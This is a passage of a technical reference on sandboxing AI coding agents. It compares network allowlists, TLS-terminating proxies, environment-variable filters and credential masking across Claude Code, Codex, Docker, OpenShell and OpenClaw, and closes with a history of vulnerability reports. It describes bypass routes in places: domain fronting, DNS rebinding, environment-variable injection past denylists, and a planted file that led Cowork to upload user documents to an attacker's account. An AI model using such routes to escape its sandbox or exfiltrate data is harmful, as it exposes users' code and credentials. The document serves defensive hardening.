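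Docker's *Local policy* offers three presets. Open permits all outbound TCP traffic. Balanced blocks traffic by default but starts with a list of allowed AI services, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Locked Down starts with no allowed hosts. Under Balanced and Locked Down, a request to a host that isn't allowed fails and then prompts the user for approval. Docker warns that the built-in list contains broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services unrelated to AI.

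Docker packages each agent with a kit, a bundle of configuration that can include network rules. These rules apply under every preset, so even under "Locked Down" the developer's own rules may not be the only ones in force. Kits matter because the agent runs inside the sandbox and has to reach its model. The August 2026 version of Docker's *Local policy* noted that Locked Down blocks api.anthropic.com until someone allows it. OpenShell's policy must also let the agent reach its model. The default policy covers Claude Code, but NVIDIA says that if a user starts Codex without a custom policy, the proxy denies the agent's calls to its model. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands, so its allowlist does not need an entry for the model.

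OpenShell's rules also specify which programs may use a destination. When a process requests a connection, the proxy uses the kernel to identify the process's executable, then checks that executable along with the host and port. It records a cryptographic hash of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. In the default policy that NVIDIA published in March 2026, only the Git program and certain Python tools could reach github.com. This limits what a stolen or newly downloaded program can do, but it helps less with the shop project, because npm and a post-install script may both run in Node.js, and a rule that lists only the Node.js program would let both connect.

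In March 2026, Docker's new local sandboxes could by default reach the whole public internet, with only private and local addresses blocked. Docker called this "allowlist mode", although it would usually be called a denylist. By May, the default was to refuse any host without an allow rule. On Docker's separate cloud platform, the Open preset still applies to every sandbox unless the account's owner changes the setting. Adding Balanced to it has no effect, because Docker combines the allow rules and Open already permits everything. According to the earlier version of Docker's *Network policies* for the platform, an empty allowlist permitted all destinations. According to the current version, it permits none, except on accounts from before the change, which keep the old behaviour.

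The products also treat private addresses, such as those of services on a company network, differently. Codex blocks a host name that resolves to a private address, even if the name is on the allowlist, unless a rule explicitly allows the address. NVIDIA's OpenShell permits private addresses for a host that the user has listed by its exact name, but for a wildcard only if the rule also names the address range. OpenShell blocks loopback and link-local addresses regardless of settings.

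These checks have the same weakness as file checks that resolve a symbolic link before the kernel opens the file, because the target can change after the check. In an attack called DNS rebinding, someone who controls a domain returns a public address when the proxy checks the name and a local one when it connects. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A complete defence would force the connection to use the address that passed the check. Codex does refuse a name if the lookup fails or times out.

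### Encrypted traffic

npm encrypts its traffic to the registry with TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the host name in npm's request, opens a tunnel and relays data that it cannot decrypt. Its decision therefore rests on a name that the client supplied. Hostile code can exploit this through domain fronting, where the visible part of a connection names an allowed host and the encrypted part names a different one that the same provider serves. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could use this technique to reach hosts outside the allowlist. In the terms of this reference, that is an enforcement fault, although the proxy is working as documented.

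Anthropic's remedy is a custom proxy that terminates TLS. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, decrypts the request, inspects it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. It can then compare the host name inside the encrypted request with the one given outside the encryption, and apply rules to individual requests. OpenShell's default policy uses such rules to let Git download from GitHub but not upload. Docker's HTTP rules match a request's method and path, so they can also allow reads from a service and block writes.

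Decrypting traffic does not by itself filter it. Claude Code's experimental `tlsTerminate` setting makes the built-in proxy decrypt traffic so that it can substitute credentials, but adds no inspection of the contents. OpenShell's proxy decrypts traffic by default but checks individual requests only where the policy specifies it. Its default `audit` mode logs violations and lets them through, so the user has to set `enforcement: enforce` to block them. In Docker's HTTP rules, adding a read-only rule for a host does not block writes if a general rule already permits that host. The developer has to deny the writes or delete the general rule.

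TLS termination also makes the sandbox harder to run. Every program in it must trust the certificate authority that issues the proxy's substitute certificates. OpenShell sets six environment variables to configure this for common tools. Some programs accept only one particular certificate from their server, and some servers require a certificate from the client. Neither kind of connection works if the proxy decrypts it, so OpenShell and Docker let users exempt such hosts from decryption. The proxy can then check only the hostname for those connections. On macOS, Go-based tools such as `gh` and `terraform` may fail certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox, and making them work with a custom proxy requires the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting. Decryption also exposes passwords and tokens to the proxy, which makes it a more valuable target.

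In Claude Code, adding a custom proxy for stronger inspection could weaken the network rules, because it replaces the built-in proxy. The allowed and denied domains, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic the custom proxy receives, so it has to supply them itself. Claude Code has separate port settings for its HTTP and SOCKS proxies, and sandboxed commands can connect to both. If the user replaces only one, the domain lists on the other do not limit what a command reaches through the replacement.

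### A standing list, a prompt or a list for one command

When an agent needs a host that is not on the allowlist, the products differ in who approves the addition and how long it lasts.

With a standing list, someone decides in advance which hosts commands can reach. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes Claude Code refuse every other host without asking the user. This suits unattended work, and colleagues can review the list like any other file. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional University of Cambridge guide, recommends starting from the Balanced preset and keeping each project's extra domains in a file beside its code, so that a second person sees each new domain before it takes effect. But every command can use every host on a standing list, so a domain that the developer added for one installation stays open to all later commands, including those that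 don't need it.

With a prompt, the user decides whether to allow a host when a command tries to reach it. The user sees the host's name, but not the data the command would send. In Claude Code, answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" saves it for future sessions. Approvals in OpenShell last until someone destroys the sandbox, and in Docker Sandboxes until someone removes the rule. Repeated approvals therefore build up an allowlist that nobody planned. Prompts also depend on someone being there to answer. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach any host not on the deny list unless a strict or managed allowlist is in force.

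Claude Code 2.1.271 introduced per-command host lists. They apply in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent attaches the hosts it needs to the command, such as `npm install` with registry.npmjs.org, and the classifier reviews the command and the hosts together. If it approves, only that command can reach those hosts, until it finishes. If the command tries another host, the proxy refuses without a prompt and reports the host in the result. The agent can then run the command again with a longer list, which goes back to the classifier. Denied domains stay blocked, and a strict allowlist disables per-command lists.

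Per-command lists limit how long a host is open and how many processes can reach it. They also show the reviewer which command needs the host, which helps because an unfamiliar file-sharing site may not look odd by itself but does when a test run requests it. But the agent writes the list, so a prompt injection can make it request an attacker's host with a plausible command, and the protection then depends on the classifier's judgement. A post-install script also runs as part of the `npm install` command, so it can use any host that npm can. A short, strict list is safer for a task whose hosts are known, while per-command lists are more useful for exploratory work that would otherwise lead to a long permanent list.

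### Network rules for the shop project

The failing test needs one package from registry.npmjs.org. The following settings permit that host on port 443 and nothing else:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org:443"],
      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

The file rules had to go in the project's settings, but the network rules belong in the user's file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, because Claude Code ignores `strictAllowlist` in a repository. As a result, they apply to all of the developer's projects. Passing them with the `--settings` option would limit them to one session. However, unsandboxed retries need to be off because they bypass the proxy, and turning them off with `--settings` also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox, including the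 `allowWrite` entry for npm's cache.

If no WebFetch rule or earlier approval has added other hosts, six connection attempts come out as follows.

| Attempt | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| npm asks for registry.npmjs.org, port 443 | Allow entry; the name resolves to a public address | Connect |
| A script asks the proxy for an unknown host | Strict allowlist | Refuse |
| A script opens its own connection to that host | No route out of the sandbox | Fail |
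| A script asks for registry.npmjs.org, port 22 | The allow entry covers port 443 only | Refuse |
| A script asks for 169.254.169.254 | Strict allowlist, since there is no name to look up | Refuse |
| A script uploads source code to registry.npmjs.org, port 443 | Allow entry | Connect |

These rules can break a legitimate installation. If the package's post-install script downloads a compiled program from GitHub, the download fails, and the developer has to decide whether to allow that host. The upload in the last row succeeds because npm's registry both serves and accepts packages, and a rule that names only a host and port cannot allow downloads while blocking uploads.

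## Product documentation: rules for environment variables and credentials

Even with the file and network rules in place, a post-install script in the shop project starts with `GITHUB_TOKEN` in its environment. A product can prompt the user when a command tries a new host, but not when a program reads a variable, because the process has its variables from the start. The launching program therefore has to select which variables to pass on before it starts the process.

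### Inheritance

On Linux and macOS, a program that starts another program passes it a list of environment variables, and most programs pass a copy of their own. A token that the developer sets in a terminal therefore reaches the agent, the shell that the agent starts, npm, and npm's post-install script. If the agent leaves `GITHUB_TOKEN` out when it launches a command, that command and everything it starts run without the token, which remains set in the developer's terminal.

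The launcher can also add or change variables. For every sandboxed command, Claude Code sets the proxy variables and, unless the user has turned off file isolation, points `TMPDIR` at a temporary directory the command can write to.

Many developers set tokens in a shell start-up file such as `~/.profile`, so a command that can read the file can recover a token even if the launcher leaves it out of the environment. A login shell runs such files, so it can restore a variable that the launcher removed. Codex permits login shells by default, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists `allow_login_shell = false` as optional hardening. A rule that removes a variable therefore needs a matching rule that blocks the files where the variable is set. The shop project has one, which blocks the home directory.

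### Secrets and changed behaviour

Environment variables are dangerous because they can contain secrets, as `GITHUB_TOKEN` does, and because they can change which program runs or how it behaves. The shell looks for programs in the directories listed in `PATH`, so with a different `PATH`, the command `npm` can launch a different program. Node.js applies the options in `NODE_OPTIONS` whenever it starts, and some of them load extra code. A filter that removes secrets does not remove `PATH` or `NODE_OPTIONS`.

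An agent can also set variables after the launcher has filtered the environment. For example, `FOO=bar npm test` sets `FOO` for that one command. Because such a variable can change which program runs, Anthropic excludes these commands from automatic approval, even in the mode that approves most sandboxed commands without a prompt. The user's permission rules and permission mode apply instead, and the command still runs inside the sandbox. An allow rule for such a command must include the assignment, as in `Bash(FOO=bar npm *)`.

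If an environment variable causes a program to run inside the sandbox, the file and network rules apply to that program. The danger is greater when a process outside the sandbox accepts variables chosen by someone inside it, because the program that process starts has the user's full rights. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses a denylist to block such variables.

### Four ways to build an environment

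The simplest launcher gives the agent all of the terminal's environment variables. Tools then work as they do in the developer's terminal, but the agent also gets every secret stored in those variables. Claude Code's sandbox passes on the developer's credentials in this way, except for any the user lists to protect.

A launcher with a denylist passes on all environment variables except those that match certain names or patterns. A denylist is easy to add to a working set-up, but secrets have no standard names. A database password may be in `DATABASE_URL` or `PGPASSWORD`, and a filter for names that contain `TOKEN` misses both.

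With a named core, the launcher inherits only a few variables that nearly every program needs, such as `HOME`, `PATH` and `USER`, so new secrets stay out without further work. The values still come from the developer's shell, so a bad `PATH` there carries over into the sandbox.

The strictest launcher starts with an empty environment and adds variables with values set in the policy. It is the only one of the four that controls values as well as names, but someone has to update the values when, for example, Node.js moves to another directory. An agent in a virtual machine also starts without the developer's shell variables, since its processes do not descend from that shell.

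Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default-deny is weaker for variables than for files. A file rule that is too strict usually produces an error, whereas a program that is missing a variable often falls back on a default. For example, many JavaScript programs check `NODE_ENV` to determine whether they are running in a test. Without it, the shop's code might load its development settings, and the test could fail for a reason unrelated to the original bug. The agent might then try to fix the wrong problem.

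### Codex's `shell_environment_policy`

Codex supports all four designs through one group of settings, which governs the variables that it passes to the processes it launches. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, implies the following order:

1. Codex takes a starting set according to `inherit`, which can be `all`, `core` or `none`. The default is `all`.
2. If `ignore_default_excludes` is `false`, Codex removes every variable whose name contains `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. The default is `true`, so this filter is off.
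3. It removes variables that match an `exclude` filter, such as `AWS_*`. Upper and lower case make no difference.
4. It adds the variables in `set`, with the values given there.
5. If there are any `include` filters, it keeps only the variables that match one of them.

An `exclude` filter therefore cannot remove a variable that `set` adds, but `include` filters can. The example in *Advanced Configuration* starts from `none`, sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and then includes only `PATH` and `HOME`. In the order above, the command receives only `PATH`. The include list removes `MY_FLAG`, even though the example sets it, and `HOME` is missing because no step supplied a value for it.

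By default, Codex passes `GITHUB_TOKEN` to every command. Codex also blocks network access by default, so a script can't send the token to a server, but a command can still print its environment variables, which puts the token into the conversation that Codex sends to the model.

The defaults are also easy to misread. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gave `false` as the default for `ignore_default_excludes`, which would mean that Codex removed `GITHUB_TOKEN` by default. It also described `set` values as always taking precedence. It is unclear whether Codex's behaviour changed between May and September or only the description. The September file's example line reads `ignore_default_excludes = false`, so a developer who copies it turns the filter on, while leaving it out keeps the filter off. Anyone who relies on the filter should write the setting explicitly.

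Filter syntax has also changed. In June, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* described only the `exclude` and `include_only` lists. The September file puts filters in a table called `filters`, and OpenAI warns against combining this table with the older lists in the same configuration layer.

Codex has separate environment variable settings for MCP servers. A user can set fixed values under `env`, or list variables under `env_vars` for Codex to forward from its own environment. A token forwarded this way reaches a process that the Codex sandbox does not cover.

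### Eight variables from the shop project

Suppose the developer's shell contains the eight variables below. The test needs `PATH`, `HOME`, `NODE_ENV` and `STRIPE_PUBLISHABLE_KEY`. The publishable key identifies the shop to Stripe, a payment service. It is not secret, since shops put it in their public web pages.

For the strictest design, the developer could write:

```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
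inherit = "none"

[shell_environment_policy.set]
PATH = "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin"
HOME = "/home/dev"
NODE_ENV = "test"
STRIPE_PUBLISHABLE_KEY = "pk_test_example"
```

The table compares this policy with Codex's default, its name filter and its core set.

| Variable | Inherit everything | Remove `KEY`, `SECRET`, `TOKEN` | Named core | Start empty and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed, policy's value |
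| `HOME` | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed, policy's value |
| `NODE_ENV` | Passed | Passed | Removed | Passed, policy's value |
| `NODE_OPTIONS` | Passed | Passed | Removed | Removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Passed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Passed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL`, with a password | Passed | Passed | Removed | Removed |
| `STRIPE_PUBLISHABLE_KEY` | Passed | Removed | Removed | Passed, policy's value |

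The name filter wrongly lets the database password through and removes the Stripe key, a public identifier that the test needs. The developer can fix both by excluding `DATABASE_URL` and restoring the Stripe key through `set`, which takes effect after the filter. `NODE_OPTIONS` still gets through unless the developer excludes it too.

The core set removes all three secrets and `NODE_OPTIONS`, but it also removes two variables that the test needs. Adding them back with `set` gives almost the same result as starting with an empty environment, except that `PATH` and `HOME` keep the values from the developer's shell. That is convenient if the shell is configured correctly, and for most projects the core set with a few additions is probably the better choice.

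### Removing variables in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox settings have no equivalent of `core` or `none` and no built-in list of credentials, so users list the ones they want to protect under `sandbox.credentials`. An entry with `"mode": "deny"` makes Claude Code unset the variable before each sandboxed command runs. For the shop project, the developer would need entries for `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `DATABASE_URL`.

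Claude Code combines the deny entries from all the settings files it loads, and no file can cancel an entry in another. A project can therefore protect `GITHUB_TOKEN` for everyone who works on it, but a developer who needs the token there cannot restore it from their own settings. Turning off file isolation disables deny entries for files but not those for variables.

These entries affect only sandboxed shell commands. If the user lets a failed command run again outside the sandbox, that command can read the token, and so can any command listed under `excludedCommands`. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` strips credentials from every process that Claude Code starts, with or without the sandbox. It also prevents any settings file from turning off file isolation, since a command without file limits could read the same credentials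 from disk. Developers still need deny entries for project-specific secrets, which only they can identify.

### Masking step by step

Some tasks need a credential. Suppose the developer now wants the agent to open a pull request, a proposal to merge the repaired code, through GitHub's interface at api.github.com. With a deny entry, the command could not log in. An entry with `"mode": "mask"` gives the command a placeholder and lets the sandbox's proxy supply the real token:

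1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session, which Anthropic calls a sentinel, and starts the command with `GITHUB_TOKEN` set to it.
2. The command puts the placeholder in a request to api.github.com, as it would the real token, and the request goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the host against the allowed domains.
4. It terminates TLS so that it can read and change the contents of the request.
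5. If api.github.com is among the entry's `injectHosts`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on to GitHub.

The real token never appears in the command's environment, its logs or any output returned to the model. If a script sends `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a third party, the recipient gets a string that is useless outside the session.

Each step depends on a setting, and the settings fail in different ways.

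| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| `network.tlsTerminate` | GitHub receives the placeholder, and the login fails |
| api.github.com in the allowed domains | The proxy does not supply the token |
| api.github.com in a list of `injectHosts` that names other hosts | GitHub receives the placeholder, and the login fails |
| Any list of `injectHosts` | The proxy supplies the token to every host in `allowedDomains` |
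| A trusted settings file for the entry | Claude Code ignores the entry, so the command inherits the real token |

A missing TLS setting or a missing host breaks the login but exposes nothing, and `claude doctor` warns if TLS termination is unavailable. Omitting `injectHosts` is riskier, because any allowed host that records or repeats what it receives could expose the token. The last mistake is the worst, because the developer may believe the token is masked when it is not. Claude Code accepts mask entries only from the user's settings, an administrator's settings or the `--settings` option. A mask entry authorises the proxy to send out a real credential, so a downloaded repository should not be able to add one. If two entries name the same variable, deny takes precedence over mask.

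Claude Code can mask just the part of a credential that matches a pattern, instead of replacing the whole value with a placeholder. This is useful for `DATABASE_URL`, which contains a host name, a user name and a password, because a program that tries to read the host name from a placeholder will fail. Partial masking lets the program start, but it may still be unable to connect, because most database drivers do not use the proxy that substitutes the real value.

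If the pattern matches nothing in a credential file, Claude Code skips the entry by default, and on Linux commands can read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. When a secret might be present in a form that the pattern misses, the user should set `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny`. Claude Code blocks files that it cannot mask safely, such as those over 8 MiB.

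Amazon Web Services (AWS) needs a different method because its clients use the secret key to sign each request instead of sending the key, and a signature made with a placeholder is wrong. Claude Code's proxy recognises the placeholder for the access key's identifier and signs the request again with the real values. The user has to mask `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` together, because the proxy uses the first placeholder to detect requests that need a new signature. Streaming uploads and requests that use presigned URLs, which are links that carry their own authorisation, fail because the proxy cannot recompute their signatures.

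### Designs in which the secret stays outside

Masking on the developer's own machine depends on a correct entry for each credential. Other products start with an environment that contains no secrets.

Docker runs a proxy on the host that adds authentication headers to HTTP requests as they leave the virtual machine. The raw credentials never enter the machine, so a forgotten entry causes a failed login rather than a leak. Similarly, if the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` is set on the host, Docker Sandboxes forward the socket of the SSH agent, a program that holds the developer's SSH keys and signs logins with them. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read the keys. No name filter would classify `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` as a secret, and it holds only the location of a socket, but anyone who can reach that socket can log in as the developer.

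Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a separate token. Anthropic limits this token to one session and to fewer rights than the user has, and can revoke it without affecting the user's login. A script could still steal the token, but would gain less access than with the user's credentials. Keeping the user's credentials out of the sandbox does not protect against credentials from someone else. In the upload to an attacker's account, the agent used a key that the attacker had supplied. As part of the fix, a proxy in the virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the machine's own session token.

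OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives similar advice to developers who use its Agents API, a service for running agents in environments that the developer supplies. It recommends using a credential broker outside the environment to add secrets to approved requests. One key has to stay inside the environment, where the agent's code can read it, so OpenAI restricts that key to connecting environments. The document also warns that storing a secret in a secrets manager does not help if the developer then copies it into the environment.

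According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version makes an environment's secrets available only during a set-up phase, which installs the project's dependencies with network access, and removes them before the agent starts. This works well for a private package registry password, but not for a credential the agent needs to open a pull request at the end of its work. It also doesn't solve the shop project's original problem, because if `npm install` runs during set-up, the package's post-install script has access to both the secrets and the network.

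### Using a credential without reading it

Masking and header injection prevent a command from reading a credential but not from using it. The proxy supplies the token for any request to a permitted host that contains the placeholder, and it cannot distinguish requests from the developer's task from those of a hostile script. If the masked `GITHUB_TOKEN` grants write access to all of the developer's repositories, a post-install script has that access for as long as the session lasts. A process that can reach the forwarded SSH socket can likewise use the developer's SSH keys without reading them.

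Anthropic learned from the Cowork upload that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there. A credential adds the functions that require a login. If the developer masked an npm token for registry.npmjs.org, which the shop project's rules already allow, a script could publish a package under the developer's name.

The remaining limits have to come from the credential or from narrower network rules. GitHub lets developers limit a token to a single repository and set it to expire, which restricts a hostile script as much as it restricts the agent. Read-only network rules, such as those Docker supports, can also help. The failing test requires neither because the package is public and the repair needs no login, so the developer can deny `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

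## Vulnerability reports: how rules changed after bypasses

Several details of current sandbox policies began as fixes for reported vulnerabilities, including the session token that Claude Cowork's proxy requires. Some fixes close a vulnerability permanently, but others only add a missing entry to a list, so the rules can still be bypassed through another missing entry.

### From a report to a changed rule

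Usually, someone outside the company finds that a product allows an action it should block and privately tells the maintainers. The maintainers reproduce the problem in a released version, change the rule or the code, and release a new version. They then publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the fixed one. The flaw may receive a CVE number from an international catalogue of vulnerabilities or a GHSA number from GitHub's advisory database. Careful maintainers also look for similar flaws elsewhere in the product.

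A report about OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that filters environment variables with a denylist, shows most of these steps. OSV's *GHSA-9gp8-hjxr-6f34* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reproduces the maintainers' notes. A group called AntAISecurityLab reported that the filter missed variables that control proxies and encrypted connections. The maintainers confirmed the problem in version 2026.3.28, changed the code on 31 March and marked the fix as unreleased. The fix came out in version 2026.3.31, and GitHub reviewed the advisory on 3 April.

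Maintainers normally release the fix first because attackers can also use an advisory to find the flaw. For an earlier OpenClaw flaw, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25496 · Npm · Openclaw* includes a note that the advisory could be published once version 2026.2.21 was on npm. A CVE record may take even longer. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41332* (2026), version 2026.3.28 fixed a flaw more than three weeks before its CVE record appeared on 23 April. A developer who watched only CVE records would have unknowingly run the flawed version during that time.

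GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) reflects the search for similar cases, as its title assigns four missing variables to the "class" of an earlier advisory. Maintainers can also add a test that fails if the flaw returns. OpenClaw's maintainers did so in version 2026.4.10, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35634 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026).

### An empty list of domains

Claude Code builds its sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic that developers can also use separately. Before version 0.0.16, the package did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy listed no allowed domains. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), dated 4 December 2025, credits the report to the GitHub user bendrucker.

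Under a default-deny policy, an empty allowlist means that commands may not reach any host. But the software enforced this policy only when the list had at least one entry. This was an enforcement fault, because the policy itself was correct, and version 0.0.16 fixed it by applying the network sandbox to empty lists too. Docker's cloud platform had a rule gap instead, because it treated an empty allowlist as permission to reach every destination.

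The fault affected only the strictest policy, which allowed no network access. A developer who chose that policy, perhaps because the task needed no network, may have had no filter at all. The filter did work for a developer who allowed registry.npmjs.org. Normal work would not have revealed a missing filter, so a developer could have noticed it only by trying a connection that should fail.

GitLab rates the flaw 2.3 out of 10 ("low") on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), assuming that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine and that the loss of confidentiality is limited. Those assumptions don't fit a coding agent well. Users who relied on an empty list to keep source code on the machine lost the protection they had installed the sandbox for, and a hostile post-install script needs only the privileges of the command that starts it.

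### An allowed domain grants everything reachable there

A third party disclosed a flaw in Claude Cowork that let an attacker use a planted file to send a user's documents to the attacker's account. The old rule allowed any request to api.anthropic.com. The new rule also requires the virtual machine's own session token and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

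Anthropic could not remove the domain from the list, because Cowork does not work without it. Its servers could not recognise the bad requests either, because the attacker's key was valid and, on the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. The information about which token belongs to the virtual machine is available only inside it, so Anthropic put the check there.

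Because of this rule gap, Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which covers every function that commands can reach at that domain. Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations.

On this view, a host's good reputation is a poor reason to allow it. Attackers can open accounts at reputable services, and the services developers use most, such as code hosts and package registries, exist partly to accept uploads. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. Allowlist reviewers should therefore ask what a command could do at each host, both with the developer's credentials and with an attacker's.

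Other developers will find the Cowork repair hard to copy. Anthropic runs the service and issues the tokens, so it can require one token per virtual machine. The developer of the shop project does not control npm, and would need a custom proxy that decrypts the traffic and permits only downloads.

### Host names that lead to local addresses

Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to. It now refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, with the exceptions described earlier. This was also a rule gap, because the policy listed names and set no condition on their addresses.

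The tighter rule breaks some legitimate set-ups. Developers often give a local server a name such as `myapp.test` and point it at 127.0.0.1, and the proxy now refuses that name even if it is on the allowlist. The error message identifies the address as local. The developer can then add the address itself to the allowlist, preferably with a port.

Anthropic's documentation gives the date of this change but does not mention a report that prompted it. Anthropic may have received a report, found the weakness in its own review, or made the change for another reason. The entry is good evidence that the earlier rule had a weakness, but it is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

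### Settings read before the user granted trust

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code acted on input from a downloaded folder before the user agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, the input was the project's settings file, which can define hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Hooks run outside the sandbox, so even a strict sandbox policy would not have contained them.

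Claude Code used to read a project's settings during start-up and then ask whether the user trusted the project. It now asks first, and reads or runs the project's configuration only if the user accepts. Anthropic fixed all three flaws this way, without changing any rules about files or hosts.

All three were coverage gaps, because the trust prompt did not govern what happened before it appeared. Saltzer and Schroeder had specifically included start-up in their requirement to check every access. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening on a local port like requests from the internet. The content may come from a stranger, even though these events feel safe because they happen on the user's own machine.

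### Who may loosen a policy

Once the user accepts the trust prompt, the project's settings take effect, and some of them can weaken the sandbox. Some sandbox rules belong in the repository, such as the shop project's file rules, so that colleagues can share them. But the person who writes a repository's settings may not be the person whose machine is at risk. A sensible principle is that any source may tighten a policy, but only trusted sources may loosen it.

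Claude Code already followed this principle for credentials, where any settings file can add a block but none can remove a block set by another file. According to its documentation, several further steps followed between versions 2.1.282 and 2.1.285. These depend partly on whether the sandbox is "admin-required". A company administrator can make it admin-required by turning off unsandboxed retries in managed settings, and a developer can do so by turning them off with the `--settings` option.

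In versions 2.1.282 to 2.1.284, an admin-required sandbox ignored a repository's `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Since 2.1.285, it has ignored all repository settings that loosen it, including extra writable directories and access to sockets. Version 2.1.285 also stopped repositories from turning unsandboxed retries back on after the developer had turned them off. It added locks that protect a single restriction without making the whole sandbox admin-required. It also limited which files can set a custom proxy.

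The table shows who can make some of these changes since version 2.1.285.

| Change | A repository's settings | The developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Block a credential | Yes | Yes |
| Take a command out of the sandbox | Yes, unless the sandbox is admin-required | Yes |
| Add a writable directory | Yes, unless the sandbox is admin-required | Yes |
| Send traffic to a custom proxy | Yes, unless the sandbox is admin-required or a network lock applies | Yes, unless an administrator has locked the domain list |
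| Turn unsandboxed retries back on | No, if the developer or an administrator has turned them off | Yes, unless an administrator has turned them off |
| Turn off file isolation | No | Yes, unless an administrator has set file restrictions |

The protection in the second row is still conditional. By default, a repository that the developer trusts can cause commands to run outside the sandbox. Those commands go through the ordinary permission rules, so the developer usually sees a prompt, but an existing allow rule can approve them silently. Administrators also have no lock to stop developers from using most of the settings that loosen the sandbox, including `excludedCommands` and `allowWrite`, in their own files.

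As with local addresses, the documentation does not attribute these changes to any report. In some cases the order of precedence between settings files was documented behaviour, and Anthropic may simply have decided that the order was wrong.

According to OSV's *GHSA-7wv4-cc7p-jhxc* (2026), a `.env` file in an OpenClaw workspace could set variables that control OpenClaw itself. Developers expect such a file to configure the project's own programs, so a product that reads it needs to prevent it from changing the product's own settings.

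### OpenClaw's denylist, release by release

OpenClaw can run commands directly on the user's computer. A command request can include environment variables, which OpenClaw calls overrides. OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026) describes a flaw in which the approval check covered the program and its arguments, but an override could make an approved program such as Git start a different helper program or load a different configuration. OpenClaw tries to prevent this with a list of variables that requests may not set. If a variable is missing from the list, there may be no sandbox to limit the damage, because a command on the host runs with the user's rights.

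In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7* (2026) reported that variables from skill settings entered OpenClaw's environment without passing through the filter. Version 2026.2.21 extended the filter to inherited variables, configuration files and commands on macOS. On 3 March, GitLab's *GHSA-xgf2-vxv2-rrmg* (2026) reported that the filter missed variables that specify the location of a shell's start-up files.

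Version 2026.3.7 added more names to the list, along with prefixes that cover whole families of names. Version 2026.3.22 fixed how OpenClaw applied the list. According to OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026), the program had applied its shared policy inconsistently, so blocked or malformed names could get through. Both ways of running a command on the host now use a single filter, which rejects such names. Averlon's *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4* lists the same code change as the fix for a set of missing package-manager variables.

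After that, most of the advisories concern names missing from the list. Three of them cover version 2026.3.31, which closed the gap that AntAISecurityLab reported and those described in OSV's *CVE-2026-41369* (2026) and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41373*. For version 2026.4.8, GitLab's advisory covers build-tool variables, and Corgea's *OpenClaw Host-Exec Environment Variable Injection* adds inherited variables. The last two advisories in the table are OSV's *CVE-2026-43584* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53864* (2026).

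| Release | Advisory | Variables missed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.7 | GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc | Helper programs and configuration for Git, npm, editors and pagers | More blocked names and prefixes |
| 2026.3.22 | GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg, GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4 | Package managers and related redirects | One shared filter that fails closed |
| 2026.3.28 | CVE-2026-41332 | Locations of Git templates and AWS configuration | More blocked names |
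| 2026.3.31 | CVE-2026-41369, CVE-2026-41373, GHSA-9gp8-hjxr-6f34 | Package registries, Docker, compilers, proxies, encrypted connections | Wider filter |
| 2026.4.8 | GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw, GHSA-w9j9-w4cp-6wgr | Build tools, interpreters and shells | More blocked names |
| 2026.4.10 | CVE-2026-43584 | Start-up of editors and interpreters, host-name aliases | More blocked names, with regression tests |
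| 2026.5.26 | CVE-2026-53864 | Two variables that control Node.js | Wider filter |

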